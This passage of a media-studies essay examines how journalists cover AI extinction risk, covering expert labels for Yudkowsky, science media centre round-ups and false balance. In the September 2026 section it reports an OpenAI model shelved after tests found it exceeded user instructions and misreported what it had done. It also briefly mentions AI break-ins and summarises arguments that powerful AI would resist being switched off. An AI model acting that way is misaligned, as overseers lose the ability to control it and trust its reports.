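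Two days after the posts, Fortune's senior AI reporter complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) that Coxon had not answered the essential question of what anyone should do about the risk. She wrote that he had offered no documents, no examples of negligence and no proposals for legislation. She also quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. This makes it hard to defend Axios' description of him as a "whistleblower".

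Forlini is right that evidence was missing, but she is too harsh about the lack of an answer, since Coxon did offer a sketchy proposal. Coxon had written that agreements between American companies to slow down were becoming more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had already pointed out that Coxon's argument was more specific than the summaries suggested. Forlini could also have put her question to people who work on the problem. She quoted two journalists on what was wrong with Coxon's post, and referred to Hubinger only as Anthropic's "head of alignment".

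### Did the press open up afterwards?

A resignation suits the news because it happens on a particular day, involves a conflict, and frees the person who resigns to talk. Researchers had left this way before Coxon, and Nolan calls such dramatic departures "not uncommon" in the industry. What he said was not new either. Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" by the reaction to news that was "not-at-all breaking", and Coxon himself acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets. Reporters could have called any of the more than 1,300 employees of AI companies who had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow the automation of AI research.

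Hubinger and Marks got into the news without resigning, but only by responding to someone who had. They worked for the same company and endorsed the same warning, but Hubinger, who gave a number, made headlines, while Marks, who gave none, appeared further down. The number may not be the whole explanation, because Hubinger was also blunter.

Forlini hoped that Coxon's example would make it easier for other researchers to speak because he had given so few details. Coverage from October to early December shows little sign of this, though again no one has counted. The Guardian went to Hinton, CBS News to Bengio, and Axios, in its column of 30 November, to the heads of the big companies. These are only a few stories, but reporters had been calling the same people since 2023.

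Journalists did sometimes cite working researchers' findings. The Associated Press's report on Anthropic's training delay included METR's estimate of how quickly the company was improving its models, and nobody had to resign or predict catastrophe to get it published. But most readers saw the estimate in a story about a decision by Dario Amodei.

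## How does the press treat AI risk thinkers without academic credentials?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has got into the news more easily than most safety researchers, but journalists don't agree on how to describe him. He is 47, left school after eighth grade because of ill health, and has no degree. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and he has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. Reporters can rely on a university's judgement when they quote a professor, but they have to assess Yudkowsky themselves.

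### Researcher, guru, fan-fiction author

When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Time magazine published a response by Yudkowsky (2023), *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. Time described him as a decision theorist, someone who studies how to make choices, and said he was "widely regarded as a founder of the field" of aligning AI. Readers will take that as a qualification, but someone can found a field and still be wrong about its subject, as the founders of phrenology were.

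The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the essay at a White House briefing. The Independent quoted him as citing "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", which makes the institute sound like an outside body that had hired Yudkowsky for his expertise. Jon Kåre Time, a Norwegian science journalist, warns in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025) that fake experts can hold posts in organisations they created. Plenty of genuine experts do too, so Yudkowsky's post at an institute he helped create isn't evidence for or against his expertise.

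Time magazine called him a "decision theorist" and wrote that he was working on aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do everything a human brain can. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* also used "decision theorist". Business Insider called him an "AI researcher" and left out "aligning", writing that he had been working on artificial general intelligence since 2001. The omission makes him sound as if he helped build the technology and is now warning about his own work.

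In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Their publishers chose flattering labels. Hachette Book Group's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls him one of the "founding researchers" of alignment, and Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls both men "pioneering researchers". Some journalists' labels were nearly as flattering. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* put "researchers" in the headline, and Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* introduced Yudkowsky as a "philosopher and computer scientist", which most readers will take to mean that he studied at least one of them at university. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called him "once an artificial intelligence researcher", which implies that he no longer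 is one.

Other writers described him in religious language. Kevin Roose, in a New York Times profile, called him Silicon Valley's version of "a doomsday preacher", and the headline called him a "prophet of doom". The Indian site DT Next reprinted the profile as *DoomsdAI* but introduced him as "a central figure in the history of artificial intelligence", so readers of the same article could start out expecting either a crank or a pioneer. Watkins (2025), in a New Statesman review titled *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, concluded that he was not "a serious person". The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) also used the word "guru" in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. These labels present him as someone who has followers rather than colleagues and who isn't expected to produce evidence.

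Some writers bring up Yudkowsky's fan fiction when they discuss him. Between 2010 and 2015 he wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel of more than 600,000 words meant to teach readers how to reason. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected to a documentary that set Fei-Fei Li, "a pioneering computer scientist", beside Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Both descriptions are accurate, but Weiss-Blatt identified Li by her main achievement and Yudkowsky by a hobby. A reviewer in Arc called him "our greatest writer of fan fiction". James Ball (2025; not the Philip Ball cited earlier) mentioned the novel with a "yes, really" in *The end is nigh*, a Spectator review, but also credited Yudkowsky as one of the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously.

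The novel belongs in a profile of Yudkowsky because it helps explain his influence. Roose routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, a little sheepishly, that it inspired their choice of career. But the novel doesn't help readers judge whether Yudkowsky is right about AI.

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, hardly features in the reviews. Watkins wrote that Soares's contribution was to curtail Yudkowsky's "logorrhea", and Soares joked to Roose that Yudkowsky wrote 300 per cent of the book while he wrote "another negative 200%". Yet Soares leads the institute's advocacy as its president and used to be an engineer at Google. A reporter uneasy about relying on Yudkowsky could have called Soares instead.

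### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a lay person could reasonably choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records. Each can mislead, and he called his conclusions a cause for "neither elation nor gloom".

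**Arguments.** Yudkowsky starts from the claim that a system doesn't become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. Whatever goals a powerful system has, acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off will probably help it achieve them, which could put it in conflict with people. Its abilities might also increase very suddenly, leaving no time to correct mistakes. Companies train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, so he and Soares conclude that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods will kill everyone.

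A reporter can follow this argument but can't easily tell whether each step holds. Goldman suggests watching how the two sides answer each other, since an expert who keeps rebutting objections, and whose own objections go unanswered, probably knows more. Ball reasonably objects that the book, though it explains current models well, skips over why safeguards would inevitably fail and why a superintelligence would necessarily kill us. Clara Collier, whose magazine, Asterisk, is read by people who take AI risk seriously, complains in *More Was Possible* that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

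Yudkowsky's answers are uneven. When asked whether stopping AI would delay cures and good tutoring, he told Roose that the benefits were real but not worth the extermination of all life. When asked whether progress in understanding the insides of AI models had changed his mind, he said it was like asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their mind about rocks falling off cliffs. The comparison only works if his theory is as secure as gravity, which his critics dispute. A reviewer for Lawfare noted that much had changed in AI since 2022 while his pessimism had stayed the same. The book comes with extensive online replies to objections, but these are a poor guide to whether its argument is right. Goldman warns about polished debaters, and Jon Kåre Time mentions that flat-earthers are good at rebuttals.

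**Agreement.** Counting the experts on each side works only if they didn't all get their opinion from the same place. Goldman's example, awkwardly for Yudkowsky, is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose a reporter gives a warning a 20 per cent chance of being true, and thinks a competent researcher is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the chance to 33 per cent. A second researcher who is just as reliable and has checked independently raises it to 50 per cent. A second who simply repeats the first leaves it at 33, and so would a hundred more. In Goldman's notation, if X already believes a hypothesis H, Y's agreement adds something only when

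P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Some of Yudkowsky's support isn't independent evidence, because people who entered the field after reading him are partly repeating him. Celebrity endorsements on a book jacket add nothing. Support from Hinton and Bengio carries more weight, because they were persuaded mainly by chatbots. Even they may not be wholly independent of him, since Bengio was alerted to the danger by a book by Stuart Russell, who discusses Yudkowsky's work in a standard AI textbook.

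Many researchers think AI might cause human extinction, but Collier reports that most of them have important disagreements with MIRI. A reporter can cite wide support for Yudkowsky's view that the danger is serious, but not for his near-certainty. The disagreements within his own circle may be more informative than that support, because slavish followers would not have them.

Goldman treats a degree as a special case of one expert vouching for another, because the examiners certify that a candidate has mastered their methods and knows the basic facts. Yudkowsky has no such certificate. He is discussed in the textbook, though, which is a stronger endorsement than his place on Time magazine's list of influential people in AI, since journalists choose that list. Roose reports that Sam Altman credits Yudkowsky with a crucial part in OpenAI's founding and has suggested him for the Nobel Peace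 Prize. Altman's praise is good evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, but it is an odd endorsement of his judgement, because Altman went on to build what Yudkowsky says nobody should build.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Yudkowsky looks better than the executives by that standard, since he has no AI product to sell and wants the whole industry shut down. But he has books to sell, an institute funded by donations and a reputation that depends on the danger being real. Watkins notes that the investor Peter Thiel provided early funding for the institute, but Thiel has since said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist", so Yudkowsky is not repeating that donor's opinions. More subtly, someone who has given his adult life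 to one idea would find it hard to abandon, and the same is true of a professor.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a lay person can get, because many claims that only an expert can assess in advance are easy to check later. For example, few people could work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day could see whether it happened.

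In Yudkowsky's favour, he was worrying about how to control powerful AI when, as Roose writes, the idea was too far-fetched for serious scientists. The Hugging Face break-in was a small example of what he had in mind. In a public exchange that ended in early 2022, he also gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Paul Christiano, the safety researcher, gave it about 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky's estimate was closer.

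Yudkowsky has also been badly wrong. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met him in the 1990s, when Yudkowsky was a teenager, told Roose that he seemed to think general AI was coming soon and that he was "the only person on the planet smart enough" to create it. His institute set out to build it, starting with a programming language of his own design. The project failed, and the systems that eventually worked came from training neural networks on huge amounts of data. Transformer's *Book Review* describes him more kindly, as a man who realised his project might be deadly and turned to making AI safe. He also once made a precise prediction of when superhuman AI would arrive, but now refuses to give dates.

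His main prediction can't be checked in Goldman's way. If it comes true, nobody will be alive to confirm it, and until then he can say that the dangerous system hasn't been built. Reporters can only judge him on his smaller forecasts, and he now makes fewer of them.

### How much should a missing degree count?

The best reason to weigh credentials heavily is that reporters can't check the reasoning themselves. Zvi Reich, who studies journalists' use of experts, told Jon Kåre Time that reporters must accept their "inferiority" to the people they interview and plan around it. A degree is quick to verify, even on deadline. Requiring one also protects readers from the many self-taught people with a theory about the end of the world, nearly all of whom are wrong. An editor who waives the requirement for Yudkowsky needs another way to screen out the others.

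The argument against judging Yudkowsky by his credentials is that no university offered degrees in AI alignment when he began, and most computer scientists who had heard of the problem thought it silly. Roose writes that he "more or less invented" the field. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Jon Kåre Time discusses, ranks lay people lowest as sources, active researchers higher, and leaders who, for example, opened new areas of study highest. Yudkowsky would rank at the bottom by education and arguably near the top by influence. The sheep farmers of Cumbria also had trouble being heard, although they could cite the condition of their sheep as evidence.

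This defence has weakened over time. Students can now write doctorates on AI safety, and conferences review papers on it, so a newcomer who avoids all outside scrutiny has less excuse than Yudkowsky had in 2001. Anderson is also suspicious of people who take their ideas to the press before presenting them to peers. Yudkowsky has co-written papers for academic workshops, but he published most of his work on blogs, where the people checking it were often his admirers. Reporters can ask two or three working safety researchers, at least one of whom disagrees with him, which of his arguments hold up.

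The subject he is asked about also matters. A computer science degree wouldn't qualify him to say what would happen if America bombed a data centre in another country. He and Soares make confident recommendations on such matters, Ball complains, while admitting that they lack expertise in them. Ball thinks their plan could start a nuclear war. A reporter should call someone who studies arms control about that part of the story.

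### Do his critics get the same treatment?

Several of the people who dismiss Yudkowsky have no background in AI research either. Weiss-Blatt's biography at the end of her Techdirt article gives her doctorate, her field and her newsletter, *AI Panic*. Adam Becker, who wrote a scathing review of the book for the Atlantic, trained as an astrophysicist. Dave Karpf introduces him in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* as someone who wrote a book about Silicon Valley. The New Statesman published Watkins's review under his name, with no description of him.

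None of these labels mentions a missing qualification, but Time magazine, Business Insider and The Decoder didn't mention one when they introduced Yudkowsky either, so leaving it out is normal on both sides. Hostile writers differ in what they mention instead, such as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic" for Yudkowsky. Described the same way, Weiss-Blatt would be "a newsletter writer" and Becker "a man who studied the stars". These are only a handful of articles, and nobody seems to have compared such labels systematically.

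Critics who fault Yudkowsky for lacking credentials don't always need those credentials themselves. Noticing that an argument skips a step, as Ball did, takes no training in AI. Saying that extinction won't happen requires more expertise, and Watkins doesn't try. After a long account of Yudkowsky's fear of death and his grief for his brother, Watkins writes, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all". The Argument's reviewer thought whether it will was the only question about the book that mattered. To help readers with that question, an editor could introduce Yudkowsky as "a self-taught researcher who co-founded the institute where he works and has warned about AI since the early 2000s", and describe his critics just as plainly.

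## What do science media centres supply when an AI risk story breaks?

When science is in the news, a science media centre sends journalists quotes from vetted scientists. Reporters on deadline can use these instead of vetting a self-taught expert themselves. The first centre opened in London in 2002, and countries including Australia, New Zealand and Spain now have their own. In September 2026, when warnings about AI dominated the news, the British, New Zealand and Spanish centres all gave reporters academics to quote.

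### From breaking news to the reporter's inbox

The London centre grew out of a House of Lords report on restoring public trust in science, according to the Science Media Centre's *Report and financial statements For the year ended 31 March 2025* (2025). In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2022), its chief executive, Fiona Fox, traced its founding to rows over the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and animal rights extremism. Fox has a journalism degree and no background in science. Times Higher Education's *Research Intelligence* reports that she got an interview for the job by arguing that the centre did not need "some brilliant postdoc who doesn't understand the media".

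When a story breaks, a science media centre's press officers ask scientists in the relevant field for written comments. They email the comments to journalists as they arrive, sometimes in several batches a day, and post them on the centre's website. Reporters "can lift quotes" into their articles or call the scientists for more. For new research, the press officers collect comments before the paper comes out, so that reporters have them when they start writing. The Science Media Centre, which has ten staff, sent out 332 sets of comments in the year to March 2025, more than six a week. It also held 51 press briefings, with an average of 14 journalists from national outlets at each.

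The Australian Science Media Centre's *Annual Report 2024-25* reports 6,702 experts in the centre's database and 39,549 media clips from 673 comments, or about 59 clips per comment. Many of the clips are presumably copies of the same news agency story, and the figures cover all of science, not just AI.

The Science Media Centre's *FAQs from journalists* (2016) explains how the London centre picks its experts. They should work for respected institutions, publish in peer-reviewed journals, have a good record in their specialism, and be willing to comment when their field is in the news. The centre doesn't choose them for their opinions. It expects any division among scientists to show in their comments, but it won't look for someone to argue the other side or seek balance from outside science. These rules would probably exclude Eliezer Yudkowsky, and could exclude safety researchers who publish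 mainly on company blogs or LessWrong.

The emails go mainly to science, health and environment reporters at national outlets. Technology, business and political reporters write many of the stories about AI, and they may never see the comments unless a colleague forwards them or a news agency that has joined the mailing list uses them.

More than 100 organisations fund the Science Media Centre, including universities, medical charities, drug companies and newspaper publishers. No institution except the Wellcome Trust and the government's research funding agency may give more than 5 per cent of the centre's annual income, a limit of £40,000 in 2024–25. The centre's *funding* list, last updated in August 2026, doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The closest link to the AI industry is probably the Ellison Institute of Technology, which gives between £10,000 and £19,999. Its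 founder, Larry Ellison, also co-founded Oracle, which supplies computing power to OpenAI.

### Ten reactions to the extinction statement

After the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement in May 2023, the Science Media Centre in London gathered comments from ten people in its *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. The table sorts them by what they said there. "Accepts" means the person treated the danger as real or possible in some form, not that they endorsed the statement.

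| Contributor | Post at the time | Position on the risk | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noel Sharkey | Emeritus professor of AI and robotics, Sheffield | Rejects | There is no evidence of an existential threat, and biased systems need regulating now |
| Martyn Thomas | Emeritus professor of IT, Gresham College | Accepts | Superintelligent systems might find a way to eliminate humans, and nothing can rule that out |
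| Nello Cristianini | Professor of AI, Bath | Neither | The people behind the statement should describe a specific path to extinction |
| Maria Liakata | Professor of natural language processing, Queen Mary University of London | Accepts | Extinction deserves attention, but fake content, lost jobs and concentrated power are more urgent |
| Mhairi Aitken | Ethics research fellow, Alan Turing Institute | Rejects | Superintelligence is a film plot that distracts from holding companies to account |
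| Tony Cohn | Professor of automated reasoning, Leeds | Accepts | Human-level AI isn't imminent, but planning for much more powerful systems should start now |
| Andrew Rogoyski | Director of innovation and partnerships, Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI | Accepts | The threat could be real, but may come through economic shock or false information |
| Oscar Mendez Maldonado | Lecturer in robotics and AI, Surrey | Turns to other harms | The worry is people misusing AI, not AI taking over |
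| Carissa Véliz | Associate professor of philosophy, Oxford | Turns to other harms | Serious damage to democracy is much likelier than extinction |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | Postdoctoral researcher in AI, Oxford | Turns to other harms | The real threat is malicious or incompetent users, not misaligned AI |

Two people reject the risk, four accept it, three discuss other harms instead and one does none of these. Some of these labels are debatable. Cohn never mentions extinction, and Rogoyski compares the economic shock he fears to Covid, which did not threaten the species. A stricter coder might count only Thomas and Liakata as accepting the risk, and group Cohn and Rogoyski with those who discuss other harms. Either way, outright rejection is a minority view. But a reporter with room for two quotes could choose Sharkey's and Aitken's, which are among the bluntest, and readers would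 think that British scientists had dismissed the warning.

The questions may have influenced the answers. Thomas's comments appear under a list of questions, including whether to worry about "the existential risk or more imminent risks", although people can worry about both. If the other nine received the same question, that could help explain why so many of them moved on to fake news and job losses.

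Two of the contributors also contradict each other about what the statement contains. Mendez Maldonado calls it "significantly more nuanced" than the headlines and mentions its warnings about chemical weapons, while Cristianini complains that it gives no scenario. Cristianini is right, because the statement is one sentence of 22 words. Mendez Maldonado was presumably thinking of other material on the Center for AI Safety's website. The press officers sent out both comments, so a reporter who copied Mendez Maldonado's without reading the statement would have repeated the mistake.

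Cristianini's comment is perhaps the most useful of the ten, though it takes no side. He recalled that when senators twice asked Sam Altman for his worst-case scenario, Altman said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". A reporter could have asked any of the signatories the same question.

None of the ten held a post in AI safety. Schroeder de Witt came closest, since he was trying to bring safety and cyber security researchers together. None said they had signed the statement. The centre seeks comments from third parties, so it understandably did not go to the signatories, but a reporter who used only the round-up would have had no one to explain their own reasons for signing.

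The centre asks, but does not require, its experts to declare any interest, paid or unpaid, that a reasonable outsider might see as a conflict. Four of the ten had nothing to declare. Cristianini had written a book whose subtitle includes the claim that intelligent machines "do not think like us". Cohn was on secondment to the Alan Turing Institute to test the common sense of AI models, Mendez Maldonado had public funding for robotics research, and Schroeder de Witt mentioned the alliance he was building. Thomas and Véliz did not reply, which is not evidence of a conflict, and none of the declared interests looks serious. But the declarations are at the bottom of a long page, where a reporter copying one quote can easily miss them.

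They also do not mention that nine of the ten contributors, all but Thomas, worked for institutions on the centre's 2026 list of funders. The sums are small, from £2,000 or less for Surrey and Queen Mary to between £10,000 and £19,999 for Oxford, and so many British universities contribute that the centre could hardly avoid quoting their staff. Surrey is very unlikely to have bought its two places in the round-up, but the centre depends partly on money from the kind of institution whose researchers it puts forward.

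### The centres in September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the Science Media Centre in London issued comments on OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of a new model. Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* first quotes Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford, but introduces him only as the lead of a governance initiative. A reporter who copied that label would have left out his safety research, which is his most relevant qualification.

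Barez said that asking a system to achieve a goal doesn't give it permission to do whatever might help. He warned that training a model to do better on the test where it misbehaved may not fix the cause, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. None of the ten comments from 2023 went into this kind of detail about how to make a model safe. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave in a group. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that the problem was no longer theoretical, but cautioned that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

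The New Zealand centre, which a government ministry funds, had published its own questions and answers two weeks earlier. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) first quotes Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington. Lensen said he would love to see a global agreement to slow AI development but found it hard to imagine at present. He pointed out that countries managed to protect the ozone layer because there was a clear alternative to the chemicals that damaged it, and switching cost much less than dealing with climate change. He was sceptical of technology companies' motives for warning about extinction, but he wanted New Zealand to set up an AI institute to deal with existential harms as well as present ones.

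Spain's centre, founded by the state's science foundation, held a briefing with three senior researchers and published an account of it on 22 September. The title of that account, SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), also includes the question "how much of it is science and how much is marketing?", though science and marketing can overlap. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded Spain's main public AI research institute, saw the narrative as marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela said there was no basis for claiming we are on the brink of an existential risk, but that AI's capability and autonomy now gave clear reason to worry about cyber security. Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, said today's tools are already dangerous, partly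 because they can behave in ways nobody foresaw.

In 2023 the London contributors mostly discussed whether an existential risk existed and whether it was a distraction. By September 2026 the academics were talking more about what had gone wrong in actual systems, who should check them, and whether to slow down. Much of that change may come from the news, since scientists have more to examine in a cancelled release than in a one-sentence statement. Putting a safety researcher first wasn't new. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, from October 2023, opens with Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded an alignment start-up and used part of his comment to describe its progress.

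The experts quoted have remained suspicious of companies. In 2023 Thomas warned that executives asking for regulation might be engaged in "anti-competitive special pleading", and in 2026 Barez worried that companies might take control of the rules for their own benefit. The centres also still rely mainly on academics in their own countries. But this sample is only five sets of comments from three centres, chosen because they concern AI risk, so it can't show how the centres' work has changed overall.

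### Do the quotes shape the news?

It is hard to tell which newspapers used these comments, because reporters can print a scientist's words without mentioning the centre that supplied them, and scientists such as Sharkey may have given similar quotes to reporters directly. No one seems to have traced the AI quotes from the round-ups into print. The three critics in the BBC's 2023 story about the extinction statement, Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Elizabeth Renieris, were not among the ten in the round-up.

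The best evidence of the London centre's influence comes from a much older dispute over whether British scientists should be allowed to create embryos containing human and animal material for stem cell research. *UK National Newspaper Coverage of Hybrid Embryos*, by Williams, Gajevic and colleagues, examined 427 newspaper items from 2006 to 2008 and found that 53 per cent of the people quoted favoured the research and 34 per cent opposed it. The centre was unusually active in this dispute. After the government proposed a ban, scientists, charities, research funders and sympathetic MPs formed a coalition to oppose it, and the centre co-ordinated its media work.

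At Easter 2008 Cardinal Keith O'Brien condemned the research in a sermon as "experiments of Frankenstein proportion". Within days the centre sent out angry replies from four scientists, one of whom suggested that the bishops wanted to promote falsehood. The replies produced a week of headlines, including the Sun's "Embryos: Cardinal 'is lying'". Williams and colleagues also found that the five arguments for the research that the press used most often were the key points of a guide the centre had written for journalists. The claim that the research could lead to treatments appeared 315 times, but opponents challenged it only 17 times.

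This doesn't prove that the centre won the argument, because newspapers might have repeated the five points anyway. The points were the obvious ones, and 223 medical charities and patient groups publicly supported the research. The centre's influence also seems to have depended on who was writing. Science and health reporters, who knew the scientists, wrote more favourable stories. As the vote in Parliament approached, political reporters took over more of the coverage, and many of their articles favoured neither side. AI coverage has also moved from the technology pages into politics, which could weaken the centres' influence on it.

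*Selling science* (Williams and Gajevic, 2013) also drew on 16 interviews with science journalists, sources and press officers. It concluded that the scientists had won their campaign convincingly, but that such campaigns raise concerns about the independence of the media and the quality of public debate. Newspapers had fewer science reporters, who had less time, while the organisations supplying them had grown more powerful.

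Speakers at a 2014 conference went further and accused the London centre of favouring corporate interests, according to GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops. Connie St Louis, a former president of the Association of British Science Writers who had studied the centre's influence on 12 national newspapers, said she would close it down. The accusation fits the AI round-ups badly, because no frontier AI company funds the centre and several of its contributors were openly hostile to the industry.

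In its defence, the centre says that funders have no influence over what it covers, and that the public is better off hearing from scientists while a story is still in the news. In an article for the Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with genetics and fertility, the centre recalled that science reporters had covered its early briefings on hybrid embryos responsibly, on the inside pages. The subject reached the front pages only when the government announced its plan for a ban. Fox believed that ministers had been reacting to tabloid headlines about a "Frankenbunny". If she was right, scientists who stayed silent would have left the argument to the tabloids.

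That defence works better for the AI round-ups than for the embryo campaign, in which the centre was helping one side to win a vote. In 2023 it published Sharkey and Thomas on the same page, though one of them saw no existential threat and the other thought nothing could prevent such a threat. The centre's promise to reflect mainstream science is a harder problem with AI, because the split among ten people who answered an email at short notice may not match the split among AI researchers.

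### A wider pool, or another narrow one?

The centre's round-ups do give reporters voices other than the famous men who usually appear in stories about AI risk. Most readers will never have heard of Liakata or Baronchelli, and neither sells chatbots. Three of the ten contributors in 2023 were women, compared with only 6 per cent of the scholars on the Reuters Institute's lists of highly cited AI specialists, though ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

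The pool is narrow in other ways. All ten worked for institutions in England, nearly all of them universities. None worked for a frontier company or a nonprofit that tests frontier models. This matters because academics often can't see what the companies see. At the Spanish briefing, Barro complained that a lack of public investment had left university research behind the most advanced AI, and that companies' secrecy made it hard to monitor what they were doing.

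A university's own press office offers an even smaller pool of experts. In September the University of Washington published answers from five of its researchers, from a range of fields, about the AI break-ins. Franziska Roesner, a computer security specialist, said the incidents would not surprise people in her field, because companies were building complicated connected systems without standard safeguards. Her colleague Noah Smith complained that the public had heard that "the beast got out of the cage" but knew too little about the cage. The quotes are good, but an editor who used only these would be relying on experts from a single employer.

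The centres therefore widen the choice for a reporter who would otherwise have called only Geoffrey Hinton or quoted Dario Amodei, but a reporter who copies two paragraphs from the email and calls nobody still relies on a small group, though a different one. Since the comments are free online, a journalist in London can also read those from the New Zealand and Spanish centres, and call Barez to ask which experiments would show that OpenAI had fixed its model. The London centre is already looking for more social scientists to comment on AI, and it could also recruit people who test AI systems for a living.

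## What is false balance, and what did climate coverage show about it?

A reporter using the Science Media Centre's 2023 round-up could have quoted one person who accepted the risk of extinction and one who rejected it. Journalists call this balance, but it becomes what critics call false balance when it makes a lopsided dispute look even. Most research on false balance concerns climate change, where critics accused reporters of presenting a handful of doubters as a counterweight to almost an entire field.

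### Balance, fairness and error

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) takes its definition of balance from the political scientist Robert Entman. His definition requires reporters to present the views of legitimate spokespeople for each side of a significant dispute and to give both sides "roughly equal attention". Neither requirement depends on who has the better evidence. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) defines false balance as portraying the parties to a disagreement, and their positions, as having comparable "epistemic standing" when they don't. Epistemic standing is roughly how well placed people are to know and how well the evidence supports them. By this definition, a story is not falsely balanced if it quotes a lone dissenter and tells readers that hardly anyone agrees, or if it gives equal space to two camps of similar standing.

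In the summer of 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on the question "Is climate change real?". It invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to argue with Philip Foster, who denied that it was real. Read refused to take part, and a virologist who presents a science podcast took his place. Terzian writes that 97 per cent of scientists at the time agreed that climate change was real.

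Journalists often use balance to show that they are fair and impartial, but balance, fairness and impartiality are different things. Fairness is about how a reporter treats people, for example by letting someone answer an accusation. Impartiality means not favouring a side for reasons unconnected with the evidence. The BBC's guidelines call for "due impartiality", which includes giving "due weight" to the main strands of argument, and a very weak argument may be due very little. A falsely balanced story may contain no false statements. For example, "Some scientists blame human activity, while others point to natural cycles" has been true for decades, but it leaves out how many scientists are on each side.

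If 97 per cent of experts agree, a debate with one expert from each side gives the other 3 per cent half of the voices, about 17 times their share (50 ÷ 3 = 16.7). The distortion grows quickly as the minority shrinks. An equal pairing overstates a 40 per cent minority by only a quarter. Terzian cites a 2021 estimate that agreement on climate change had reached 99.9 per cent, which means an equal pairing would overstate dissent by a factor of 500. A reporter who picked two experts at random from a field split 97 to 3 would get one from each side only about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), so reporters who produce such pairs much more often must be looking for the dissenter.

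This arithmetic is a simplification because it counts every expert equally. The essay *A dangerous balancing act* points out that scientific consensus rests on the strength of the evidence, not on popularity. A head count is still useful to reporters because experts have usually examined the evidence, which reporters usually can't do themselves.

### Why reporters balance

In 1992 the communication researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". A reporter who has neither the time nor the training to find out which scientist is right can at least show readers that the scientists disagree.

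Balance also protects reporters from accusations of bias. During Britain's 2019 election campaign, the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's own fact-checkers found that they weren't, but its main television bulletin presented Boris Johnson's claim and Jeremy Corbyn's rebuttal without saying who was right. The researchers who compared the two versions, whom Terzian quotes, suspected that the bulletin's editors were worried about looking biased. The BBC had already checked the claim, so lack of time can't fully explain the bulletin's approach.

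Giving both sides equal weight works better in politics, where the habit began, than in coverage of climate science. Whether burning coal warms the planet doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but voters can disagree about a tax because they want different things, and a reporter who gives both sides their best arguments helps readers decide.

People who know that reporters look for an opposing view can supply one. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, in which a group from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations set out to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. The plan had a media budget of $600,000. The group would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

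### What the newspapers printed

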